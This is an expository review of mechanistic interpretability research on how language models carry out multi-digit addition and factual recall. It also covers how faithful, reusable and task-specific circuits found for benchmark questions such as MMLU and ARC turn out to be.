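$$\hat c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + g}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

where *g* is 0 in one case and the largest possible carry in the other. If the two results differ, the model picks one at random. When adding two numbers, the largest possible carry is 1.

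For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry of 1 into the hundreds with or without a carry from the units. The first digit of the answer, 440, is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they carry into the hundreds only if the units carry into the tens. The heuristic doesn't determine whether the units carry, so the model has to pick between 3 and 4 for the first digit without that information. The correct digit is 4, because 7 + 5 = 12 carries into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds, giving 402.

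Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which both write one digit at a time. The models did well when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, and poorly when those digits added up to 9. They did poorly even on sums with no carries, such as 256 + 142 = 398. Uncertainty about whether a carry is coming explains this, whereas difficulty with carries in general would not.

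The numerical match is less convincing, because the prediction treats all 19 possible digit sums as equally likely. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, on the basis that the model gets 18 of the sums right and guesses when the digits add up to 9. They measured 97.1% to 98.0% for Gemma and 94.6% to 97.5% for Mistral. But 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so random guessing on these would give an accuracy of about 95%.

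Even if all of Gemma's errors in its best run were on these doubtful sums, it would still get about four in five of them right rather than half, so it seems to have some information beyond the next digit. That information is probably weak, since a classifier correctly predicted the units digit from the internal states of Gemma and Mistral at this point less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

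With more operands, the carry can take more values and the next digit settles it less often. If all digits are equally likely, the heuristic's expected accuracy on a digit that receives a carry is roughly

$$1 - \frac{k-1}{20}$$

for *k* numbers, up to ten. This gives 95% for two numbers, 85% for four and 55% for ten. Baeumel and colleagues, again weighting all sums equally, predict 88% for four. They report that the models' accuracy on the first digit followed their predicted decline closely, though it was somewhat lower than predicted for 8 to 11 numbers. A single imperfect rule can therefore produce a steep fall in accuracy without any change of mechanism.

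Llama-3-8B has a similar weakness, but at the boundary between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to write "223" before it computes the last three digits. The hundreds digits add to 9, and a carry from the tens passes through them into the thousands. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for such sums, but not for sums in which the hundreds digits produced the carry themselves.

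These tests describe the models' behaviour and don't identify the components that look ahead. They also cover only small models from 2023 and 2024. A shallow look-ahead isn't inevitable in a transformer. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained on multiplication, that reads and writes a space before each digit of the answer. The model learned to represent the incoming carry at that space, so it can work on the carry before it writes the digit.

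### Missing heuristics or weak ones

A model could get a problem wrong because it has too few heuristics for that problem, or because the relevant heuristics give the right answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared these explanations in Llama-3-8B, using 50 problems it got right and 50 it got wrong.

They first counted the heuristic neurons whose rules applied to each problem. The problems the model got wrong had more such neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't explain the errors. They then added up how much these neurons raised the right answer's logit, accounting for how active each neuron was. This total was slightly higher for the problems the model got right.

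The result suggests that errors come more from weak heuristics, where a neuron activates but barely raises the right answer's logit, than from missing ones, where a neuron fails to activate on a problem that fits its rule. But the difference was small, and the comparison leaves out support for wrong answers. The model can output 168 instead of the correct 158 because 158 gets too little support or because 168 gets too much.

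Nikankin and colleagues also selected the neurons using only problems that the model answers correctly, so the analysis could be missing neurons that matter mainly on difficult problems. Including them would only raise the count for wrong answers further, but it could change the comparison of logits.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) links individual errors to carries more directly. It assumes that the model usually adds the digits at each position correctly, so a digit that is 1 too low indicates a missed carry and a digit that is 1 too high indicates an extra one. If so, the model uses the same mechanism for right and wrong answers, and the wrong answers come from a wrong carry. An off-by-one error alone doesn't prove this, since weak heuristics could also produce a neighbouring number.

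### Repeating one step

Nesting adds steps to a problem without requiring a new operation. In *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2026), Both, Hoover and colleagues trained tiny transformers on expressions such as add(9, add(3, 4)), keeping only the last digit of each sum. The model solves the innermost part first, writes add(9, 7), and then writes 6. Problems with more operands and deeper nesting were harder.

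The main model has only one transformer block, which it applies four times for each token by feeding the block's output back in. It reuses that block for every written step, so a deeper expression takes more steps but no more components. An ordinary transformer can also reuse its components if it writes out the steps, but to solve the whole expression in one pass, its later layers would have to repeat the work of earlier ones.

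The researchers measured the size of the smallest model that could learn each task, which is not the same as the size of the task's circuit. Training on addition together with easier operations, such as finding the largest number, reduced the necessary model size by a factor of 2 to 7. Training on addition together with alternating addition and subtraction did not help, although the two tasks look similar.

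Analysis of the models' number representations suggests that easier operations helped because they taught the models properties of numbers, such as their order and whether they are even. When the researchers randomly rearranged the addition table so that these properties were no longer useful, including easier operations made learning harder. Broadening the range of tasks can therefore reduce the model size needed if the tasks share useful representations, but this doesn't show that a circuit in an already trained model would shrink as the prompts broaden.

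### The problems that drop out

Most of the circuit studies leave out the problems on which the model's mechanism is most likely to fail. Nikankin and colleagues found and tested their circuit only on prompts the model answered correctly. Rai and colleagues excluded arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, which got 28.6% of two-number sums right, and in GPT-2, which got none right. The search for digit groups left out all sums that involve carrying.

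Filtering out problems the model gets wrong is reasonable, because a faithfulness score usually means little on them. But the remaining problems are easier than the task as a whole, and the difference grows as the task gets harder.

Suppose a model guesses whenever one digit of look-ahead isn't enough, and is otherwise right. With two numbers, about 100 of 1,000 random sums require a guess, and the model gets 50 of them right. Keeping only correct answers reduces the share of sums that require a guess from 10% to about 5%. With four numbers, the share falls from 30% to about 18%. The ones that remain are lucky guesses, but they look like successes of the mechanism in the dataset. A circuit that reproduces these answers would appear to handle distant carries that the model itself can't handle.

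Researchers could avoid this by measuring which components support the model's own answer, whether it is right or wrong, as de Varda and colleagues did for number words. They could then compare similar sums that the model gets right and wrong, such as two sums whose tens digits add to 9. If the same components produce both answers, the model is probably using one unreliable mechanism. If ablating some components affects only the correct answers, the model may have an additional mechanism for carries that it doesn't always use.

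## Factual recall across many facts

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model must have stored the answer during training and be able to retrieve it. It can't derive the answer from a rule, as it can when adding two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. Broadening this task involves new subjects as well as new wordings, and each new subject requires a fact that the model usually can't work out from the others.

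### From the subject to the answer

A fact has a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (the city it is in) and an attribute (Paris). The usual account of how models recall facts comes from a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, summarises it as three steps:

1. Early MLP blocks enrich the subject, adding information about the Eiffel Tower to the residual stream at "Tower".
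2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the last token extract the attribute from the enriched subject.

In this prompt, the model processes "Tower" without access to the words after it, so the first step can't depend on whether the question concerns the city, the height or the architect. The early blocks therefore add many attributes at once, and the model picks one later.

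Later work has complicated this account of the extraction step. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small on 225 prompts about capitals, made from 15 templates and 15 countries. They found that heads 9.8 and 10.0 carry the country's name to the last token, where a late MLP block converts the country into its capital, such as "France" into "Paris". When they decoded the residual stream after each layer, the country stood out at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10. The two accounts are compatible, since head 9.8 can also turn some countries into capitals by itself.

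Agarwal measured the layer at which the relation and the subject each begin to control the answer in four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method replaces the last token's state with its state from another prompt, one layer at a time. If the original prompt asks for the capital of France, a state from a prompt about the language of France should change the answer to "French", and a state from a prompt about the capital of Japan should change it to "Tokyo".

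In Llama-3-8B, changing the relation worked from layer 10, but changing the country worked only from layer 20. If a change counts as working when it succeeds more than 40% of the time, the gap was 10 to 16 layers across the four models. With other cut-offs the gap ranged from 4 to 20 layers, but changing the relation always worked from an earlier layer than changing the country.

Agarwal also replaced the state at the subject. Doing this in the early layers changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, so the later layers still read from that position. But the result doesn't show how early the enrichment happens, because replacing the state of "France" in the first layers is almost the same as writing a different country in the prompt.

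### Several weak contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked more closely at how the model produces its answer at the last token, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They wrote prompts by hand for ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They give the total as 106 prompts, but the counts in their table of relations add up to 93. They kept only prompts for which the model ranks the right answer among its top ten.

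For each attention head and MLP block, they calculated how much its output at the last token directly adds to the logit of each possible answer. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could also separate what the head takes from the subject from what it takes from the relation. Besides the right answer, they tracked other attributes of the subject (such as "Paris" when the question asks for the country) and other answers to the same kind of question (such as "Italy"). They found four mechanisms:

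- Subject heads read from the subject and raise its attributes, whatever the question. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, a subject head still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads read from the relation and raise many possible answers to it, such as a range of countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLP blocks at the last token raise many possible answers to the relation without favouring the right one.

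Here is an invented example for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". The numbers are contributions to each word's logit.

| Mechanism | France | Paris | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| MLP blocks | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Total | 8.7 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The subject heads alone would rank "Paris" first, while the relation heads or the MLP blocks alone would rank "Italy" first. "France" still has the highest total by a wide margin, because it is the only word that all four mechanisms raise strongly. Even without the mixed heads, it would lead by 6.2 to 4.6.

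Real heads show the same pattern less clearly. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", mixed head 22.15 adds 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball" from the relation tokens, so the relation tokens alone would favour the wrong word. It adds 0.40 to "basketball" and about 0.27 to "games" from the subject tokens, which puts "basketball" ahead.

Across the dataset, subject heads supply 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. These shares exclude several components that lower the logit. Removing the direct contribution of any one mechanism raised the model's loss on each of the eight relations in the ablation test, by between 11% and 714%.

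Chughtai and colleagues argue that narrower circuit studies miss some of these mechanisms because they usually compare the right answer with only one alternative. In the invented example, the relation heads and the MLP blocks each add 0.2 less to "France" than to "Italy". A circuit search comparing the two countries would treat both mechanisms as slightly harmful, although together they supply 4.2 of France's 8.7 logits. For the same reason, the original IOI study missed whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Chughtai and colleagues found the extra mechanisms by tracking more possible answers, not by collecting more varied prompts.

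The four mechanisms aren't the same in every model. In Pythia-6.9B, head 26.6 attends only to the relation but often raises the right sport for each athlete. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head raised the same sports for everyone. So in the larger model, some information about the subject moves to the relation tokens before the head reads them.

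Adding a condition to a question can also bring in another route to the answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies questions whose answer depends on a date, such as who was president of a country in a given year. In one route, the date changes the model's representation of the subject, and attention heads then read out the answer for that year. In the other, information about the date goes directly to the last token, where MLP blocks favour the answer that fits it. Most questions use both routes, and their contributions add up. A circuit found using undated questions probably wouldn't include the parts that handle the date.

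### A circuit for each relation

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for a separate circuit for each of 14 relations in GPT-2 medium. They removed an edge if setting it to zero hardly changed the probability of the right answer, then tested each circuit on facts not used to find it. For six of the relations, the table shows the share of these new facts for which the right answer is among the ten most likely words.

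| Relation | Edges | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to native language | 92 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Object to category | 102 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Landmark to country | 278 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country to language | 329 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Fruit to inside colour | 433 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Country to capital | 451 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

How well the circuits transfer to new facts varies widely by relation. Averaged over all 14 relations, the circuits score 0.47 and the full model scores 0.44, but individual circuits can score far above or far below the model. The fruit circuit loses most of the model's ability, and the capitals circuit can't be judged because the full model already fails on those test facts.

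The circuits for languages and landmarks do much better than the full model. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components add noise that the circuit leaves out. These circuits may instead contain mostly relation mechanisms. There are few common languages, so a circuit that ranked all of them highly for every country would often get the right one into the top ten without recalling anything about the country. Scoring each circuit on whether it ranks the right language above another common one would distinguish between the two explanations.

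The 14 circuits have 4,680 edges in total, and fewer distinct edges if they overlap. This total doesn't indicate how many facts the circuits cover, because Yao and colleagues treat each MLP block, which has 4,096 neurons in GPT-2 medium, as one component. A block can have the same number of edges whether it stores ten capitals or ten thousand.

A search at the level of neurons suggests that even a relation has no small, exclusive set of components. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. Deactivating more of them makes the model fail on more facts with that relation. Some neurons serve several relations, including ones with little in common, and deactivating one relation's neurons can improve performance on another. A circuit for many relations could therefore be smaller than the separate circuits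 added together, but the relations may also interfere with one another.

Most of this work uses fixed phrases, but Popovič and Färber (2026) used ordinary sentences with annotated subjects and attributes in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They trained a simple classifier to identify the relation from what each attention head adds just before the model produces the attribute. With five possible relations and five training examples of each, the classifier was right about 90% of the time in all four models, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when it could use only what the heads took from the end of the first entity's name.

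So information about the relation is available in varied text, and much of it comes from words other than the subject. As with the classifiers for carries, this doesn't show that the model uses the information, let alone that it uses the same circuit in every sentence.

### Rewording the question

If a fact had a fixed location in the model, different ways of asking for it should lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each wording of a question, they found the "knowledge neurons", the MLP neurons that appear to store the answer. With $\mathcal{N}_i$ as the set for wording *i*, a fact's consistency score is

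$$CS = \frac{\left|\{n : n \text{ is in at least two of } \mathcal{N}_1,\dots,\mathcal{N}_k\}\right|}{\left|\mathcal{N}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{N}_k\right|}.$$

In Llama-3-8B, three search methods all classified the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. These facts had an average score of 0.03. The other facts scored only slightly higher, at 0.16 to 0.19, so most of their neurons also appeared for only one wording. The 77% depends on the cutoff for calling a fact inconsistent, and noise in the search could explain part of the low overlap.

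Erasing the neurons gives stronger evidence. In Llama-3-8B, Chen, Cao and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons for one wording of each fact. For the inconsistent facts, the erasure score was 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on the others. For the consistent facts, it was 0.28 on that wording and 0.30 on the others.

Chen, Cao and colleagues also erased every neuron found for any wording. This raised the score for inconsistent facts on the other wordings to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated questions intact fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, more than doubled. They conclude that the neurons are tied to the question rather than to the fact, and that attention determines which neurons the model uses.

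The neurons involved can change with the wording even if the model doesn't store a separate copy of the fact for each one. Words after the subject can't affect the enrichment at the subject, so if only those words change, any change in the neurons must come from later tokens, where the model handles the relation and extracts the answer. If the relation comes first, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", its wording can affect the enrichment too.

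Diffusion language models, which can use text on both sides of a missing word, don't have this restriction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that the first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject. It reports that letting the subject attend only to the relation's words in that layer recovered 84% of the effect of its full attention. In such a model, a new wording can change the input to the store, wherever the subject appears in the sentence.

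*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) warns that locating a fact in a model with a single question can be inaccurate, and recommends using several questions in several languages.

Even when a question's wording is fixed, recall of the fact can't be traced to a single place in the model. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied 2,000 facts in each of two models. For a question about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they looked for a small set of layers that have to process her name for the model to answer "German". In all other layers, they replaced the model's state at her name with its state from the same question about Bill Gates.

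| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average length of the path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80% | 83% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The lengths count the initial token embedding as a step. For most facts, several layers have to work in sequence, and a second set of layers can do the same job. In Llama, the second paths end at layer 14 on average, compared with layer 5 for the first. Hochman and colleagues note that the model may never use these second paths unless someone intervenes. Still, as with IOI, a search can find more than one sufficient circuit.

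### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, is the largest effort to understand a model's store of facts in detail. It studies a single relation, the sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball or American football. For each athlete, Pythia-2.8B gives the correct sport a probability above 50%. A name such as Michael Jordan requires the model to look up the full name, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the sport.

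They reduced the model to a much simpler circuit with three parts:

1. The first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token. For names with two tokens, this is roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last.
2. MLP blocks 2 to 6 turn this sum into a representation of the athlete, including the sport.
3. Head 16.20 reads the sport from that representation and raises its logit.

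The extraction part was very simple. The Google DeepMind team replaced the whole computation from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from the weights of head 16.20, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed the rest of the prompt and all attention after the first two layers, accuracy was still 94% if they kept enough of the later MLP blocks, and 85% if they stopped at layer 6. So the model looks up the sport whenever it processes the name, whether or not the question is about sport.

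That left five MLP blocks with about 50,000 neurons to explain. The neurons that matter most for the sport depend on neurons in earlier blocks, so the lookup takes several steps, which contradicts the hypothesis that each neuron detects a full name directly. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the sport also rose steadily through all the blocks. This contradicts a second hypothesis, that the first few blocks turn each name into an arbitrary code and the later ones look up the code, because the classifier should then find nothing about the sport until the lookup begins. After six to seven months of full-time work, the team gave up on finding a neuron-level algorithm.

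Google DeepMind also gives a theoretical reason why a simpler explanation of the subnetwork may not exist. Circuit explanations rely on intermediate results that many inputs share, such as a carry in addition or a repeated name in IOI. Pure memorisation has no such results, since knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help with Donovan Mitchell's. A neuron might respond with a strength of 3 to LeBron James, 1 to Aaron Judge, and so on for every athlete, and the only complete description of it would be that list. Google DeepMind argues that the same is true of the whole subnetwork, so that explaining it means writing out the table of names and sports.

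This argument covers ideal cases, and the team acknowledges that most real facts allow some guessing. For example, a surname may suggest a country where some sports are more popular. English plurals are a clearer case, because a model can add "s" to most nouns and memorise exceptions such as "children". Where such rules help, a circuit may contain readable intermediate steps for the rule alongside an unreadable list of exceptions.

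### How large the store must be

The list has a minimum size, whatever its form. Suppose that each of *N* subjects has an answer drawn at random from *M* possibilities. There are $M^N$ possible sets of facts, and a store with *B* bits has only $2^B$ possible states. To be able to hold any of these sets, it needs $2^B \ge M^N$, which gives

$$B \ge N \log_2 M.$$

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove a more general version of this bound and show that a transformer can come close to it. Their simplest store is a single matrix. Each subject *x* has a random vector $e_x$ of length 1 and *d* numbers, each answer *y* has a similar vector $u_y$, and the matrix adds up one term for each fact:

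$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top,$$

where *f(x)* is the right answer for *x*. Multiplying the matrix by $e_x$ gives back the vector for the right answer, plus noise from all the other facts. The right answer scores about 1, and the noise from the other facts in a wrong answer's score is roughly $\sqrt{N}/d$. With *d* = 1,000, the noise is 0.1 for 10,000 facts but 1 for a million facts, by which point it would drown the answer. The matrix has $d^2$ parameters, so the number of facts it can hold grows almost in proportion to its parameters.

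Nichani and colleagues prove a similar result for MLP blocks and for a one-layer transformer. They also trained small transformers on made-up facts, and the number of facts the models could store was again proportional to the number of parameters. The models could store many of the facts in attention parameters instead of MLP parameters, so a model's facts are not necessarily all in its MLP blocks.

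Storing a million facts takes at least 10 million bits if the facts cover 100,000 subjects with 10 relations each and every relation has 1,000 possible answers, because each fact takes $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$ bits. If we assume for illustration that a parameter holds 2 bits, these facts need 5 million parameters, or about 0.06% of Llama-3.1-8B. A billion such facts would need 5 billion parameters, more than 60% of the model.

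By this count, a million facts take up little space, and a circuit that contained only their store could be a small part of a large model. But the circuit would grow in proportion to the number of facts, with no upper limit. The best use of limited space is to store the most common facts first and leave out the many rare ones, much as one theory predicts for skills in general.

The minimum is also far smaller than what researchers find in trained models. The sports of 1,500 athletes take at most $1{,}500 \times \log_2 3 \approx 2{,}400$ bits to store. The five MLP blocks in *Fact Finding* have about 260 million parameters, because they also store everything else the model retrieves when it processes a name. A circuit that includes the relevant neurons therefore also includes much that is unrelated to sport.

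The bound applies only to facts that the model can't derive from others. Suppose a model stores the city of each of 100,000 landmarks and also needs to give their countries. Storing a country for each landmark, out of 200 possible countries, would take about 760,000 bits. If the landmarks are in 1,000 cities, the model could instead store a country for each city, which takes about 7,600 bits, and look up the landmark's city and then that city's country. A circuit for both relations could then be barely larger than a circuit for cities alone, though it would need an extra step.

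### Whether a lookup table is one component

The parts of the circuit that depend on the relation can stay small as subjects are added. One head's weights are enough to read the sport of 1,500 athletes, and relation heads raise the scores of much the same countries for every landmark. New relations may need new parts, but relations can share some parts, and there are far fewer relations than facts.

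Training can also produce the relation part first. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified model with many more subjects than relations goes through a stage where it answers from the relation alone. Asked for the capital of France at that stage, it would name some capital, but not reliably Paris, because it still has to store the capital of each country.

Arguably, a large lookup table is still a simple mechanism. A phone book with a million entries is no harder to understand than one with a hundred. If the whole table counts as one component, the circuit for factual recall consists of that table, some heads that route information, and some that extract it. Researchers already treat the token embedding this way, as a single table with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Nanda and colleagues recommend thinking of the early MLP blocks in the same way and studying how later layers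 use their output.

Work on building fact stores by hand gives the objection some support. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to construct an MLP that holds a chosen set of facts, rather than how to find them in a trained model. People can therefore understand how a network could hold a table of facts without being able to read the table in a trained network.

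Crossing out one number in a phone book leaves the others readable, but erasing enough neurons to remove a fact under every wording made Llama-3-8B much worse at unrelated questions. Treating the model's store of facts as a single component is reasonable for explaining how it answers a typical question, but of little use for predicting which facts it has wrong or for removing one fact safely.

A circuit that keeps whole MLP blocks can easily be compact, because it includes everything stored in those blocks, even facts that nobody used to find the circuit. Its edge count could level off after a few dozen facts and stay flat for the next million. If researchers instead counted only the neurons needed for the facts in the dataset, the count should keep rising until the dataset covers most of what those blocks store.

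## Benchmark questions and single-prompt circuits

The prompts in the previous sections follow patterns, even when those patterns vary, but exam questions mostly don't. MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, includes questions on supernovae, international law and the cause of a patient's leg pain, and the ARC tests cover school science. Each question may need different facts, so one circuit may not cover even a single subject. Some researchers therefore look for a circuit that explains the answer to one question, while others find circuits for many prompts and measure what those circuits share.

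### A circuit for one question

A circuit for a skill doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer, as Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Query Circuits*. If a model recommends surgery, for example, the doctor needs to know whether an irrelevant detail in the patient's record influenced the recommendation.

The main tests run Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, on 1,595 questions from nine MMLU subjects. The corrupted prompt keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The search therefore looks for edges that relate the question to the options.

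The usual faithfulness score, *f*, is unstable here because removing the question may hardly change the model's preference. Wu and Barez replace it with normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

$$\mathrm{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(G) - m(C)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}\right|, 1\right) = 1 - \min(|1 - f|, 1).$$

NDF is 1 for a perfect match, falls equally for overshooting and undershooting, and can't go below 0. The table shows three marketing questions. Its first three columns of numbers show how much more probable the right option is than the average wrong one.

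| Question | Intact model | Question removed | Circuit | Usual score | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 2, the model favours the right option more strongly without the question than with it. The circuit's NDF of 0.68 means it comes fairly close to the model's behaviour, including the weaker preference for the right option when the question is present.

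EAP-IG works poorly on single questions. On astronomy questions, it needs about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model's total, to do better than a random selection. Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and to edge scores that don't account for how edges work in combination. Averaging over a dataset dilutes accidental high scores, but this can't be done with a single question.

Their solution is best-of-N sampling:

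1. GPT-4o writes nine paraphrases of the question.
2. EAP-IG scores the edges separately on the original question and on each paraphrase.
3. Each of the ten sets of scores gives one circuit of a chosen size.
4. The researchers test all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's total, the selected circuits had an average NDF of about 0.6 across the nine subjects. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Averaging the scores over all ten wordings didn't help, possibly because it lowers the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording.

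### How much of the score comes from selection

Keeping the best of ten circuits inflates the score, as it did when Rai and colleagues kept the best score from several groups' circuits. Wu and Barez tested how much selection alone could achieve by choosing the best of ten random sets of edges. The best score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so selecting from purely random circuits can't explain the result at 5,000 edges. However, they also had some success on astronomy questions by adding noise to the original scores or randomly replacing some of the circuit's edges. Paraphrases worked better, but part of their benefit may come from having more attempts. Testing each selected circuit on a fresh paraphrase would show how much of its score is specific to the wording used for selection.

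*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that the more faithful of two circuits can behave worse on new prompts, even when both are the same size and come from the same search method.

Some evidence suggests that the selected circuits aren't just due to chance. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from the prompt itself, five from other IOI prompts, and one from the whole task. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas seven random sets of that size would almost never share any. Searching the original prompt alone would have missed another 23 edges that the other six circuits all contained.

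They also tested whether circuits with a higher NDF are more useful for changing the model. They took 32 sentences for which GPT-2 small strongly prefers "he" or "she" because of a stereotype, and removed gender-related features found in the best and worst of ten circuits. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. NDF therefore helps predict which circuits are useful for changing the model, although removing even the best circuits' features lowered the average probability gap by only 0.063, from 0.542.

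### Removing the circuit

Wu and Barez also did the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. The rest of the model had an NDF of only about 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and ARC, similar to a random circuit's. They conclude that the critical information flows through the circuit.

This test doesn't distinguish good circuits from bad ones. The edges outside the circuit score equally poorly whichever search method found it, even when the circuit has a low NDF. Removing almost any set of highly ranked edges may disrupt the model. Removing the same number of random edges would be a useful control.

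### Which part of the question the circuit covers

The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects what a circuit for exam questions contains. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark changes the labels of the options, for example from letters to numbers, but keeps the question. Wu and Barez point out that the resulting circuits mostly contain edges for matching labels, not for recalling facts or relating the question to the options. High faithfulness across many subjects could then mean only that the model chooses a letter the same way in each subject.

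Zhang and colleagues used these label changes to test whether ARC circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. An ARC-Challenge circuit with 1% of the edges in Gemma-2 2B matched the model's answer on 80.3% of the questions the model got right, but on only 54.4% of those it got wrong. Mistakes made up 38% of the questions used to find the circuit, so a shortage of mistakes can't explain the difference.

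Part of the gap arises because the model tends to choose its wrong answers by small margins, so a slight mismatch between the circuit and the model can change them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of right answers and 54.9% of wrong ones, but only 46.7% of the right answers with margins similar to those of the wrong ones. On ARC-Easy, however, Gemma's circuits still matched right answers 15 to 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones after adjustment for margin.

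### What recurs from prompt to prompt

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how much the circuits for different prompts overlap. The study used five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. For each task, Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by keeping the top *K*% of units.

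The task's circuit, $S_P$, consists of the units that appear in at least a share *P* of these single-prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that the task's circuit covers:

$$\mathrm{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If each circuit were a random 10% of the units, almost no unit would appear in half of the circuits, so reuse at *P* = 50% would be about zero.

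Li and Subramani also tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They set the circuit's units to zero, measured the drop in the task's accuracy, and subtracted the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The table gives their results for EAP-IG with *K* = 10% and *P* = 50%.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across prompts | 88.6% | 3.9% |
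| Extra damage from ablating the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the same parts recur on most prompts, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own circuit, because the circuits share many of the same MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components, and in every task an average of at least 20 of them are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so each circuit contains most of them, and the task circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for addition contain all 28 MLP blocks.

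A circuit described in such large units can therefore look stable on broader prompts partly because every task uses the same blocks. This stability is weak evidence that the model answers different questions in the same way.

Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with random sets of components to check that the circuit matters more than an arbitrary part of the model. They tried to match the circuit's number of heads and MLP blocks, but when a circuit contains nearly every MLP block, too few remain outside it to form a matched set. This makes the comparison for whole components harder to interpret.

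Few neurons recur from prompt to prompt, but those that do are important. In Gemma 2 2B, a single-prompt circuit has about 24,000 neurons, while the circuit of neurons that recur across a task's prompts averages 2,242. Ablating the task's own neurons removes all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the colour and ARC questions, compared with 26% to 31% for another task's neurons. Some of the non-recurring neurons in each prompt's top 10% probably have little effect and rank highly because of noise, but reuse was much lower for neurons than for whole components at every circuit size from 1% to 30%.

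Features, the more interpretable units from a second network, gave results closer to those for neurons. Average reuse in Gemma 2 2B was 17% for features and 9% for neurons. For IOI, ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the right name's probability. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the template and that the features that produce the right name vary between prompts. If so, keeping only the recurring features could remove the ones needed for the right answer.

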